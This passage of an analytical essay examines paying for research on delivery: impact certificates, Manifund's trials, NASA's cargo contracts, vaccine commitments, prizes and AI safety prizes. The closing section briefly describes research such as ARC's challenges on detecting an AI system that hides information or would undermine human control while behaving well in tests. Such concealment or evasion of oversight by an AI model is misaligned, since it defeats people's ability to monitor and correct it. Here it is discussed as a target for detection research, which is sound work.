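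Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar proposal with Optimism, a company that builds on Ethereum. Matuschak summarises their reasoning in *Retroactive public goods funding*: people are often much surer how valuable a finished project was than how valuable a new one will be. Under the proposal, a "results oracle", which could be a panel of experts, commits to rewarding projects that have delivered. Buterin also suggested that the final funder announce a value for a finished project and buy any share at that price, so that the funder can't play investors off against one another.

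In *Impact Markets* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains how a foundation and an investor could both gain. Suppose malaria projects cost $1m each, and a successful one is worth $5m. A foundation whose picks succeed a quarter of the time spends $4m in grants for each success. An investor whose picks succeed half the time spends $2m. If the foundation buys each success from the investor for between $2m and $4m, the foundation saves money and the investor makes a profit.

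At the start, an investor has to guess whether the project will work, what the funder will think it is worth, and whether the funder will pay. Suppose a team wants £600,000 to train village well-keepers, which the charity never asked for. An investor sees a 40% chance that the charity will value the result at £5m in three years' time, and a 70% chance that it will then keep its promise. The average payment is

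0.4 × 0.7 × £5m = £1.4m.

If the investor wants 15% a year, the shares are together worth about £920,000 today, so the team has to sell 65% of them to raise £600,000. If the charity were certain to pay, the shares would be worth £1.3m and the team could keep more than half. If the investor thought the charity was less than about 46% likely to pay, the team couldn't raise the money even by selling every share.

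A team that raises only £400,000 may be unable to start. Alexander therefore favours Kickstarter's rule, under which nobody pays unless pledges reach the target.

He is less sure who should keep the profit. Foundations might value an excellent AI safety researcher at $10m a year, while the researcher earns an ordinary engineer's salary. If foundations had to buy the work at its full value, they would pay more than ten times as much for the same output. Christiano saw a related risk that funders would pay the going rate for work that someone would have done anyway.

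### The Manifund experiments

Manifund, a charity that grew out of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, built a website for trading impact certificates and ran five rounds in 2023 and early 2024.

| Round | Money and projects | Organisers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting mini-grants | Investors spent $33,220 on 18 projects; the funders paid about $31,000 | Alexander: 4 out of 10; Manifund: 7 out of 10 |
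| Open Philanthropy essay contest | Five essays had certificates; none of them won | 2 out of 10 |
| Manifold Community Fund | $16,000 paid to 12 projects | A simple prize would probably have worked as well |
| ChinaTalk essay contest | $6,000 in prizes | No investors took an interest |
| Astral Codex Ten (ACX) Grants 2024 | Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects | "Okay", but with too few investors |

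Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* (2023) describes the first round. Five judges valued each project after six months, and Alexander and Manifold planned to pay the median valuation. At those prices only one project made a profit. An investor had bought a 100% stake in a course on rationality at the University of Maryland for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. The organisers then raised their offers for two other projects they liked, so three of the 18 projects made a profit.

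Alexander and Manifold's Austin Chen doubted the investors' choices. The largest investment, $8,000, subsidised betting on the prediction market Polymarket, and the judges struggled to see what it added. Nobody invested in a news site based on forecasts, which its creator had valued at $20,000, so he built it with his own money. The judges valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project in the round.

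Hindsight also helped less than expected. One project, a market for funding investigative journalism in India, was still unfinished when the judging began, so the judges had to predict whether it would work, as ordinary grantmakers do. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander let the project's owners choose between $1,000 at once and a later valuation of up to $10,000.

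This round's small budget and short deadline make it weak evidence of how a large market would perform. Still, the people who risked their own money in it didn't reliably choose what the final funders wanted.

The 2024 round had a different handicap, because investors could choose only from projects that Alexander had passed over when he gave $1.35m in ordinary grants to 33 others. When few investors appeared, Manifund recruited 24 people to invest a donor's money, starting with $500 each, and they allocated about $17,000. Five funders agreed to judge the finished projects in 2025 as if each were a grant application certain to succeed.

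In 2023, Manifund sent projects $2.01m through grants and $45,000 through certificates. By early 2024, it was less excited about certificates and had not found a way to use them that led to better funding decisions.

The organisers returned to the subject in 2026. They had hoped that small trials would prove the concept, but at that scale the benefits didn't justify the complexity. Good investors were scarce, and coordinating everyone was expensive. When one organiser proposed a session on impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, nobody signed up. The organisers still considered impact markets the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. But they argued that founders could get many of the benefits by setting up an ordinary company, which can sell shares under settled law and accept prize money from a philanthropist.

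A company settles who owns what, but its investors still need a buyer to pay for the finished work. Manifund had already identified this buyer as the hardest participant to find, because most donors think of giving as paying for future work. A donor who waits until the work is finished can also benefit from it without paying.

### When failure is free, however harmful

A project's certificates are worth nothing whether it achieves nothing or does terrible harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, argue that investors will therefore finance projects that everyone expects to do more harm than good. In Alexander's example, a $1m project has a 75% chance of curing malaria in Senegal, worth $5m, and a 25% chance of causing cancers that cost $100m. On average it does more than $20m of damage, yet its investors can expect to receive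 $3.75m.

A team with limited liability faces the same temptation when it works for a large success fee. Resale makes the problem worse because the most enthusiastic future buyer sets the price, and a careful foundation can't stop a careless one from buying. After a lucky success, even a careful foundation may convince itself that the danger was never serious.

One proposed remedy is to pay no more than a project's expected value before it began, counting everything that could have gone wrong. Denis Drescher, who helped run a separate impact market, calls this "attributed impact". In a discussion under *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, he said he was not confident that this and his four other safeguards would be enough. A funder that followed the rule would pay nothing for the malaria project, but the project's investors would still profit on average if there were a better than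 27% chance, as they saw it, that another buyer would pay $5m for a success. The rule also requires the funder to estimate risks, which is part of the work retroactive funding was supposed to save.

The discussion of Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's article produced other suggestions. A team could post a deposit that the funder destroys if the project proves harmful. The deposit would have to exceed $11m to make the malaria project unprofitable, and a deposit that large would exclude the teams that most need outside money. The market could instead require insurance against the full cost of any harm. Insurers would have to estimate the risk, and they would charge at least $25m for the malaria project. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population.

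Allowing sceptics to bet against the shares wouldn't help. If a harmful project has a one-in-ten chance of a $1m payment, its shares are worth $100,000, and anyone who bets on a lower price loses money on average.

Drescher and his colleagues replied that they could vet every certificate and close their site if necessary. That protects their own market, but a rival could open one with weaker rules. Other commenters pointed out that investors in start-ups also share in the gains and can avoid bearing the harm. One answer was that a harmful business usually stops growing and its victims can sue it, whereas some projects do lasting damage without growing.

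Research that other people could misuse fits that description. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt are particularly worried about dangerous experiments in virology and machine learning. One example from the discussion was a published list of the most dangerous virology experiments under way. The list might persuade governments to stop the experiments, or it might help someone repeat them. Nobody can withdraw the list once it is published, and a funder that looks back after three years may see any new rules that result but not the misuse, which could come later.

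In fields like these, a funder can require teams to get approval before they start and refuse to reward those that don't. The funder will then miss some of the unexpected projects that retroactive funding is meant to encourage, but that loss is acceptable where a single project could do irreversible harm.

### Will the funder still pay?

In the well-keepers example, doubt about the charity's promise reduced the value of the shares by 30%. For the first Manifund round, Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* cited Alexander's good record of paying what he had promised as assurance. A reputation may be enough for a promise of $20,000, but investors would want more security for $20m.

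A funder can go bankrupt. In July 2022, Astral Codex Ten suggested the FTX Future Fund as a possible large buyer of certificates. The fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the people who ran it, and FTX collapsed four months later. A solvent foundation can also appoint a more cautious director or lose interest in malaria. Having several possible buyers reduces these risks. According to Clancy and colleagues, US agencies generally can't spend money after the period that Congress sets, so an advance market commitment may need an outside body to hold the money.

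When there is a fixed target, the charity can put the success fee in escrow, where a third party holds the money and must release it once an agreed judge confirms the result. Escrow protects a team much less when there is no target, because the charity can lock up £1m for the best work on clean water, but no investor knows how many projects will share it. Alexander notes that if investors put $10m into projects competing for a $1m pot, they will get back a tenth of their money on average.

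Escrow is also expensive for a funder with better uses for its money. If the charity keeps £5m in escrow for three years at 4% a year, while its other investments earn 10%, it gives up about £1m, as much as the research costs.

### Does waiting save the funder money?

In *AI safety prizes* (2026), Delaney argues that high investment returns are a reason to pay later. A donor whose assets are growing very fast can keep them invested while the teams work, and Delaney thinks this could easily more than double what the money buys. A commenter replied that the teams also discount delayed payments. If everyone can earn 100% a year, a team values £2m in a year's time no more than £1m today.

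Both arguments follow from the discounting behind the success fee. If *r* is again the team's cost of capital, the funder's assets grow at a yearly rate *g*, and the funder pays *n* years after the team spends £1m, the average cost to the funder in today's money is

£1m × ((1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*))ⁿ.

| Growth of the funder's assets | Team's cost of capital | Cost today of £1m of research, paid for three years later |
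|---|---|---|
| 4% | 15% | £1.35m |
| 15% | 15% | £1m |
| 45% | 15% | £0.5m |
| 45% | 45% | £1m |

With a three-year delay and a 15% cost of capital, the donor's assets would have to grow by about 45% a year to double what the money buys. This also requires that the team's backers can't earn that much themselves. If the donor holds shares that anyone can buy, the backers will want a similar return from the research contract. Delaney's argument is more plausible for a donor who owns part of a private company that outsiders can't invest in.

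Delaney also expects that advanced AI could later help judge the results, so scarce experts wouldn't have to assess grant applications now. That advantage doesn't depend on anyone's rate of return.

Fast-growing assets are usually risky, so they are poor security for a promised payment. Suppose a donor sets aside £2.5m of shares to cover a £5m fee, expecting the shares to double in value. If they halve instead, only £1.25m is available when the fee falls due. Teams that foresee this will ask for a higher fee or insist on cash in escrow. To provide the cash, the donor has to sell the shares and give up the growth that made waiting attractive.

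## What happened when governments and donors paid on delivery?

Governments and donors have tried most of these arrangements, but almost never with a comparison group that received ordinary grants. It is therefore easier to establish what each programme produced than what effect paying on delivery had.

### NASA's cargo spacecraft

In the mid-2000s, NASA gave Kistler Aerospace a contract to carry supplies to the International Space Station, then withdrew it amid legal challenges. NASA replaced the contract with an open competition, Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), as Clancy and colleagues describe. NASA was about to retire the space shuttle. Without new American spacecraft, the station would be about 40 tonnes short of cargo between 2010 and 2015, according to *NASA* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

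Each company proposed its own milestones, such as design reviews, tests, rounds of private fundraising and a flight to the station. NASA negotiated a fixed payment for each milestone and paid only after a review confirmed the company had met it. The company had to find the rest of the money itself. The sums below come from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013).

| Company | NASA's original offer | What became of the offer | Result |
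|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $278m, in 2006 | Raised to $396m | Reached the station in May 2012 |
| Rocketplane Kistler | $207m, in 2006 | Ended after NASA had paid $32.1m | No spacecraft |
| Orbital Sciences | $170m, in 2008 | Raised to $288m | Reached the station in September 2013 |

Rocketplane Kistler, which had taken over Kistler Aerospace, couldn't raise enough private money. Satellite Today (2007) reported that the company missed its fourth milestone in May 2007, and that NASA gave it formal notice in September and ended the agreement in October. Within days, NASA offered the remaining $174.7m to new bidders. NASA had lost less than a sixth of the money it had promised the company, and it used the rest to fund Orbital.

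The two surviving companies, SpaceX and Orbital, covered more than half of the development costs but finished late. The agreements allowed less than three years, although NASA officials told the inspectors that such projects usually take five to six. SpaceX took almost six years and Orbital more than five and a half. Paying by milestone did not prevent the delay, but it protected NASA from the cost.

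Much of COTS's reputation rests on an estimate of what SpaceX's Falcon 9 would have cost to develop under NASA's own management. NASA's cost model put the figure at about $4.0bn with NASA's traditional approach and $1.7bn with a more commercial one. But the breakdown in NASA (2015) assumes cost-plus payment in both cases, so the modelled saving comes from leaner engineering and management, not from paying on delivery. Fixed payments may well encourage a company to be lean, but SpaceX had worked that way since its founding in 2002, four years before its agreement with NASA.

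A second difficulty is that the milestone payments were the smaller part of the reward. In December 2008, before either company had flown a demonstration mission, NASA signed fixed-price contracts worth $3.5bn for 20 supply flights, about five times what it paid the two companies for development. SpaceX was close to bankruptcy, so the supply contract may have mattered more to its survival than any single milestone payment.

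Five other companies signed agreements under which NASA gave them advice but no money. According to GAO, all of them either quit or made little progress, partly because they couldn't attract investors. This suggests NASA's money made a difference, though NASA presumably chose to pay the companies it thought strongest.

The supply contracts also show how payment on delivery can weaken once the funder depends on the result. By 2013, Orbital was on course to collect up to 70% of the price of six of its eight supply flights before its spacecraft had flown. The inspectors objected to about $150m of these payments. NASA's manager replied that delaying the hardware would pose a greater risk to the station than the payments did to the agency. He may have been right, but a funder in that position has little power to withhold payment.

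### Milestones for fusion power

The US Department of Energy adapted the method to nuclear fusion. In May 2023 it chose eight companies to design pilot power plants. World Nuclear News' *US awards USD46 million funding, aiming for fusion pilot plant* reports that $46m was available for the first 18 months of projects that could last five years. Congress had authorised $415m up to the 2027 financial year, but it has to approve the money each year, so a company that meets its milestones still can't be sure of funding for another phase.

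As with COTS, the department pays a fixed sum once it has verified a milestone. According to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *If scaled up, DOE Milestone program could truly catalyze fusion energy*, the company's own share of its first-phase costs is more than two-thirds. The "protracted negotiations" over milestones ended in June 2024, more than a year after the department had chosen the companies, according to Nuclear News' *DOE opens Milestone fusion pilot plant program to new companies and teams* (2025).

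By January 2025, several companies had passed early milestones. In June 2025 the Department of Energy invited new teams to apply for the money left in that year's budget. A year later it accepted a power plant design from Xcimer, a laser fusion company. Xcimer can now earn up to $30.5m more for further milestones, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion firm Xcimer announces fresh DOE milestones award* (2026). Under the department's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, only teams that met their first milestones can enter later phases. In the same document, the department requests $135m for all its fusion partnerships with companies, up from $100m in 2026.

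None of these payments was for energy. According to Power Magazine's *DOE Approves Xcimer Energy Fusion Power Plant Design*, Xcimer's accepted milestone was a 724-page submission with performance targets, costings, safety analyses and a plan for developing the technology. Expert reviewers can judge whether such a document is thorough, but they can't verify that the plant would work. The science is still at an early stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) notes that only one laboratory had achieved ignition, the point at which a reaction releases more energy than went into starting it. Each of that laboratory's ignition reactions lasted less than a billionth of a second.

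The programme's supporters point to private investment. The Department of Energy's *New Awards from DOE Will Support Acceleration of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2025) compares the $46m of public money with the more than $350m that the eight companies had raised since their selection, a ratio of more than seven to one. But investors were already enthusiastic about fusion. The Congressional Research Service reports that fusion companies raised nearly $9bn between 2021 and 2025, and that Commonwealth Fusion Systems alone had raised $1.8bn in 2021, before the programme opened. The department's review may help these companies more than its money does. Thea Energy's (2026) press release announcing new investors mentioned that the department had certified its plant design. A company with little private money has more to gain from such certification than one that investors are already competing to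 fund.

### Fixed prices for development

Under COTS, a company that ran out of money lost only its remaining payments. A fixed-price development contract is harsher because the supplier still owes the finished product.

The US government long discouraged paying for research on delivery. Under the old text of the federal purchasing rules, agencies were normally supposed to reimburse the costs of research and development, because nobody could estimate them with confidence. The Navy's experience with the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, supported the rule. In 1988 the Navy signed a fixed-price contract with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it. The aircraft got heavier, the schedule slipped and costs rose sharply, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 1991 before receiving any aircraft. The government and the contractors fought in court over who owed whom until 2014.

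The overhaul of the rules that began in 2025 kept both kinds of contract. It strengthened the preference for fixed prices but exempted research from the new requirement for written justifications, so the preference is weakest where nobody can specify the work.

Boeing has recorded losses of more than $7bn on the KC-46 refuelling aircraft, which it agreed to develop under a fixed-price contract in 2011. The contract capped the government's share of the development cost at $4.9bn. The project had seemed suited to a fixed price because Boeing based the aircraft on the 767, an airliner it had built for decades, and the Air Force had detailed requirements. Much of the trouble came from a new camera system, which lets the operator watch the fuel boom on a screen instead of through a window. The images were distorted in some lighting, and the boom could scrape the aircraft being refuelled.

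The Air Force did not bear those losses, but it didn't get what it had ordered on time. It accepted the first aircraft in January 2019 with the cameras still faulty, and withheld up to $28m per aircraft as an incentive to fix the cameras. In April 2020 it released $882m of that money to help Boeing through the pandemic, although the cameras still did not meet the requirement, which illustrates that a penalty is hard to enforce against a supplier the funder can't do without.

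NASA's contracts for carrying astronauts allow a more direct comparison. In 2014 NASA promised fixed prices of $4.2bn to Boeing and $2.6bn to SpaceX, each to develop a capsule and fly crews to the station. SpaceX carried its first astronauts in May 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, took two astronauts up in June 2024, but its thrusters malfunctioned and NASA brought it home empty. Kowatek's *As NASA increasingly relies on commercial space, there are some troubling signs* puts Boeing's losses at more than $2bn and its delay at seven years, and blames a company culture formed by cost-plus contracts.

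Both companies worked under the same kind of contract, so the form of payment can't explain the difference between them. SpaceX had a head start because it had already flown a cargo version of its capsule under COTS. Boeing was also having serious engineering problems in its airliner business, which isn't government work. NASA benefited from having two suppliers, because the stranded astronauts could come home with SpaceX.

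Losses on this scale affect future bidding. In 2023, Boeing's finance chief told investors that the company did not intend to sign any more fixed-price development contracts. A funder can make a supplier absorb an unexpected loss once, but the next supplier will ask for a higher price or decline to bid.

Buyers may be partly to blame. The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry group, complains that some agencies sign fixed-price contracts and then manage them as if they were reimbursing the supplier's costs. The group's members would benefit from less supervision, but the complaint is reasonable. A buyer that keeps changing the design or demanding reviews raises the supplier's costs without paying it more.

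### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year in the 2000s, mostly in poor countries. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn to an advance market commitment (AMC) for vaccines against it. The scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries.

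A manufacturer that joined promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return it received a share of the $1.5bn in proportion to the capacity it promised, paid as an extra $3.50 on each of its early doses. GSK and Pfizer each began by committing 30 million doses a year, 15% of the 200 million target, so each could earn 15% of the fund, or $225m. That was enough to top up about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of what each had promised to supply over the ten years.

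By 2020, according to CGD, vaccines bought through the scheme had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The subsidy works out to about $2,100 per life saved, but the true cost is higher for two reasons. The subsidy excludes the $3.50 or less that Gavi and the countries themselves paid for every dose. The calculation also includes every life the vaccines saved, although donors would surely have bought some of the vaccines without the AMC.

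Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, objected that the money rewarded research the companies had already done. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000. The improved versions from GSK and Pfizer, which covered more of the strains found in poor countries, were in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. European regulators approved GSK's vaccine in March 2009, months before the AMC formally opened. The companies could also expect large profits from selling the same vaccines in rich countries.

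In their 2020 paper, Kremer, Levin and Snyder accept that the donors had chosen a product close to completion, and judge the scheme mainly on whether it got companies to build capacity for poor countries. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which appeared at about the same time without an AMC. In countries supported by Gavi, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. In *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, Stan goes further and credits the scheme with speeding up both the development and the distribution of the vaccines by about five years. The rotavirus comparison supports only the claim about distribution. It also covers just two vaccines, which could have spread at different speeds for other reasons, such as differences in supply or in how urgently countries wanted them.

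The third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, is a better test of whether the promise encouraged research, because it had no large market in rich countries to fall back on. Its new pneumococcal vaccine won international approval in December 2019 and sold for $2 a dose. But the Serum Institute also had grants from the Gates Foundation to help develop the vaccine, so nobody can say how much push and pull funding each contributed.

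### Frontier and carbon removal

Frontier applies the idea to a less mature technology, removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. Stripe, Alphabet and other companies launched it in 2022 with $925m. Stan estimates that buyers had spent $30m on carbon removal before then. The commitment has since grown to $1.8bn, according to CGD.

Frontier pays the youngest companies in advance for small amounts of carbon removal, knowing that some will never deliver. It signs contracts with larger suppliers to pay an agreed price for each tonne once they have removed it. The first of these contracts, signed in 2023, will pay Charm Industrial $53m if it removes 112,000 tonnes by 2030, or about $470 a tonne. Charm turns crop waste into oil and pumps it underground.

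By mid-2025, suppliers across the industry had delivered only a few per cent of the permanent carbon removal that buyers had ordered. Many of Frontier's contracts run until about 2030, so the low figure does not yet mean failure, but most of the $1.8bn is still evidence of demand, not of carbon removed. Frontier's influence is also hard to separate from that of other funding, because Microsoft has bought far more permanent removal than Frontier and the US government offers a tax credit for each tonne of carbon that a company stores.

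Carbon removal is also easier to verify with some methods than with others. A company that captures carbon dioxide in a machine can meter the gas as it goes underground. A company that spreads crushed rock on fields, which slowly reacts with carbon dioxide, has to estimate the amount removed from soil and water samples and a model. Two tonnes can have the same stated price even when the evidence for one is much weaker.

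### One mandate, two fuels

Of the cases here, the US biofuel law of 2007 is the closest to a controlled comparison, because it guaranteed demand for both a mature fuel and an immature one.

| | Corn ethanol | Fuel from fibrous plant matter (cellulosic) |
|---|---|---|
| US output in 2007 | About 6.5bn gallons | Almost none |
| Volume the 2007 law planned for 2022 | 15bn gallons | 16bn gallons |
| Volume regulators finally required for 2022 | 15bn gallons | 0.63bn gallons |

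Corn ethanol producers knew how to ferment corn starch. They needed more factories, which guaranteed sales helped them finance. Cellulosic producers first had to break down tough stalks and leaves into sugar, cheaply and on a large scale. For 2012, the law called for 500 million gallons of cellulosic fuel, and producers registered about 20,000. Several companies built commercial plants over the following years, then closed them or went bankrupt. Most of the fuel that eventually counted towards the cellulosic target was gas from landfills and farm waste, which regulators made eligible in 2014.

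Some of the cost fell on companies that had no part in the research. For 2011, refiners had to pay several million dollars for credits because the cellulosic fuel they were required to buy did not exist. In 2013 a federal court threw out the cellulosic requirement for 2012, ruling that regulators had set it to encourage the industry when they should have predicted how much fuel the industry would produce.

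The comparison is imperfect. The law required regulators to reduce the cellulosic volumes if output fell short, so the promise of demand was weaker than it looked. Investors in a new plant risked seeing the requirement shrink just as the plant opened. By the early 2010s, corn ethanol also already made up about 10% of most American petrol, which was as much ethanol as many cars could safely use. Corn ethanol had other help too, including a tax credit until 2011. A firmer promise might have persuaded more companies to keep trying, but they would still have had to find a way to turn straw into sugar at a price that drivers would pay.

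### Prizes for flying, driving and landing

The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10m for the first privately built, reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 km twice within two weeks. The organisers announced the contest in 1996 without having the money. They later bought an insurance policy that would pay the prize if somebody won by the end of 2004. Twenty-six teams entered, and SpaceShipOne, designed by Burt Rutan, won in October 2004.

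The target was so clear that nobody disputed the result. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had spent more than $20m on SpaceShipOne, at least twice the prize money. He and Rutan must have wanted something else as well, whether fame, a business or the pleasure of doing it, and they might have built the craft without a prize, though perhaps not by 2004. Virgin Galactic licensed the technology and planned to carry tourists within a few years, but did not begin regular commercial flights until 2023.

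In 2004 the defence agency DARPA offered $1m for the driverless vehicle that finished a 142-mile desert course fastest, within a time limit. Fifteen vehicles started. The one that went furthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered just over seven miles, so DARPA paid no prize. Nineteen months later it offered $2m for a 132-mile course. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.

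Such a large improvement in such a short time suggests that the contest focused people's efforts, and the teams in the second race could draw on what they had learned from the first. But DARPA had also paid for research on driverless vehicles since the 1980s, much of it at Carnegie Mellon, whose two vehicles came second and third in 2005. Volkswagen and Intel supported the Stanford team. The prize may therefore have rewarded progress that twenty years of grants had made possible. The desert race also tested only part of the problem, because it had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic. DARPA had to run another contest in 2007 for driving in a mock town, and self-driving taxis did not carry the public without a safety driver until 2020.

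The Google Lunar XPRIZE, announced in 2007, offered $30m in total, including $20m for the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. XPRIZE extended the deadline several times and paid $5.25m for intermediate achievements in 2015, but in January 2018 it announced that no team would be able to launch in time.

The Soviet Union had landed an unmanned craft on the Moon in 1966, so the task did not require new science. The main problem was probably money. SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, carried on without the prize and spent about $100m on a lander that crashed in April 2019. Even with a 50% chance of success, a team that spent $100m would have needed a $200m prize to break even on average, ten times what Google offered. Fame or sponsorship had to make up the rest, and for most teams they didn't. Later landings also suggest that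 money was the main problem. In 2024 and 2025, two American companies landed craft on the Moon after NASA had agreed to pay each of them roughly $100m to carry its instruments.

People remember the spectacular contests, so we can't tell from single ones what prizes usually do. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) studied all the competitions in a long series, run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939. The society received about 15,000 entries, for machines such as ploughs, threshers and steam engines, and awarded nearly 2,000 medals and cash prizes. The cash prizes came to more than £1m in modern money.

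More and larger awards attracted more entries and were followed by better patents in the same branch of technology. One of the study's measures of patent quality was whether inventors paid to keep their patents in force. Medals had a greater effect than cash. Inventors could use a gold medal in advertising, so they probably valued it for the sales it would bring.

If a society offers prizes in fields that are already advancing, the prizes will seem to cause the advances. Brunt and his co-authors could partly rule this out, because for some of the period the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule announced years ahead. The link between prizes and patents was especially clear in those years. They also found no sign that inventors had merely switched from other kinds of work. This is stronger evidence that prizes cause invention than any of the modern contests provides. But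 it concerns machines that a workshop could build and a farmer would buy, so it applies much less to research that takes ten years and has no customers.

### Clear targets and mature technology

Two features of these programmes partly explain their results. The ratings in the table are judgements, and the maturity column describes the technology when the offer opened.

| Programme | How exact was the target? | How mature was the technology? | Result |
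|---|---|---|---|
| COTS | Exact: deliver cargo to the station | Mature; new to SpaceX | Two of three paid companies succeeded, late |
| Fusion milestones | Exact for each step, but many steps are designs | Immature | Early steps passed; no power plant |
| KC-46 | Exact and very detailed | Mature aircraft, immature cameras | Delivered late, with large losses for Boeing |
| Pneumococcal AMC | Exact | Almost finished | Large supply, soon after opening |
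| Frontier | Exact for some methods, estimated for others | Immature | Many contracts, few tonnes so far |
| Corn ethanol mandate | Exact | Mature | Met |
| Cellulosic mandate | Exact | Immature | Missed by more than 95% |
| Ansari XPRIZE | Exact | Fairly mature | Won after eight years |
| DARPA desert races | Exact | Close to ready | Failed in 2004, won in 2005 |
| Google Lunar XPRIZE | Exact | Mature, but expensive | Nobody won |

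An exact target was clearly not enough, since the cellulosic mandate and the Moon prize both failed with targets as easy to check as any in the table. Maturity separates the successes from the failures better. The main exception is the Moon prize, where the offer was too small for the cost. A funder can correct that mistake with more money, but no realistic sum would have made cellulosic fuel available on the dates in the law.

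A product's maturity depends on its hardest component. The KC-46 was a familiar aircraft, but its camera was new and caused much of the delay. A funder that wants to pay on delivery could identify the part of the job nobody has done before and fund it separately, with a grant or a milestone payment, before fixing a price for the rest.

Judging a technology's maturity by whether somebody later succeeded with it risks circular reasoning. Few people would have called driverless cars close to ready on the evening of the 2004 race. It is safer to judge by what people knew beforehand. Corn ethanol was on sale in 2007, and the new pneumococcal vaccines were in trials with thousands of children, while cellulosic fuel had no commercial producer.

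Clancy and colleagues argue that how well a funder can specify a solution depends on how mature the field is. Cellulosic fuel is a partial exception. Nobody could make it cheaply, but it was easy to specify because it had to do the same job as an existing fuel. Most of the other products in the table also had a familiar purpose, such as carrying cargo, preventing a disease or driving along a road, so a funder could define success by that purpose without knowing how anyone would achieve it.

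The table has no case of a vague target, because funders rarely offer large sums on delivery for something they can't define. The nearest example is the contest for substitutes for chicken and fish, which required judges to assess taste and ended in a dispute over whether anyone had won. The successes in the table are therefore evidence about cases where the funder knows what to buy but not who can supply it. They offer almost no evidence about cases where the funder is also unsure what to buy.

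## What have prizes and bounties for AI safety research produced?

Funders of AI safety research usually know which problem worries them but can't specify a solution. Their early prizes therefore went mostly to the entries that judges found most useful. Organisers have since looked for narrower tasks, with results that a computer can score or a reviewer can reproduce. This makes payment easier to settle, but the task may not be the right one.

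### A short history, 2017 to 2023

The AI Alignment Prize invited essays and papers on how to make advanced AI do what people want. Paul Christiano funded the prize, which paid about $60,000 over four rounds between November 2017 and the end of 2018. It received more than 40 entries in the first round but only about ten in the last. Among the winning entries, Scott Garrabrant's essay on why a measure fails once people aim at it grew into a paper with David Manheim, and Alexander Turner's proposal for limiting an AI system's side effects led to peer-reviewed papers. But Garrabrant already worked on such questions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Turner was a doctoral student, so both might well have done the work without a prize.

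In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, an AI system might guard a diamond and predict what the security cameras will show. Its internal workings may contain the information that a thief has taped a photograph over the lens, and ARC wanted a way to train the system to report it. ARC couldn't describe a correct solution, but it could often describe a case in which a proposal would fail, so it paid for proposals that its published counterexamples didn't already rule out. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody solved the problem, but ARC got a collection of ideas, reasons why each fails, and the names of people who were good at this unusual kind of work.

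The Inverse Scaling Prize, which opened in June 2022, had a much more definite target. Language models generally improve as they get larger, and the organisers wanted tasks on which they get worse, since these might reveal harmful habits that training encourages. They offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000. From more than 80 submissions, they awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each but no first or second prizes. The winning tasks became a public test dataset. Google researchers then tried the 11 tasks on a larger model and found that performance still declined steadily with size on only four. OpenAI later used one of the other seven to show that GPT-4 had reversed the trend. The submissions had fairly met the prize's criteria, but most of their findings held only for the models available at the time.

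### Predicting a network without running it

In 2026 ARC returned to prizes with the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with the contest platform AIcrowd. A computer can score the task. The challenge is central to ARC's current research programme, whereas ARC describes its earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to its research.

Entrants write a program that predicts the average output of a neural network from its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Each layer of the network multiplies the values it receives by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero:

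*h*₀ = *x*,  *h*ₗ = max(0, *W*ₗ*h*ₗ₋₁).

The organisers choose the weights *W* at random. The program has to estimate the average of each value in the last layer over inputs *x* drawn at random from a bell curve.

ARC wants a better method than the obvious one of running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. It hopes eventually to find out whether a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Such a system might behave well in every test that people think of, but a method that works from the weights might reveal the problem without anyone having to observe the bad behavior. ARC hopes to solve random networks first, because they are the easiest case, and then work out how to adapt the methods to each step of training. It already had methods that beat sampling on wide networks, but they broke down as the number of layers grew.

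The scoring rule, as AIcrowd explains it, multiplies an entry's error by the share of the compute budget it used. In Phase 1 that share counted as at least a tenth:

score = error × max(0.1, *C* / *B*).

Here the error is the average squared difference from a reference answer, *C* is the number of arithmetic operations the program performed, and *B* is the budget. Lower scores are better. A program that only samples can halve its error by doubling its inputs, but this also doubles its compute, so above the minimum its score stays the same. To rank higher, an entrant has to get more accuracy out of each operation.

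| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening or closing date in 2026 | Opened 28 May | Opened 18 June | Closed 17 October |
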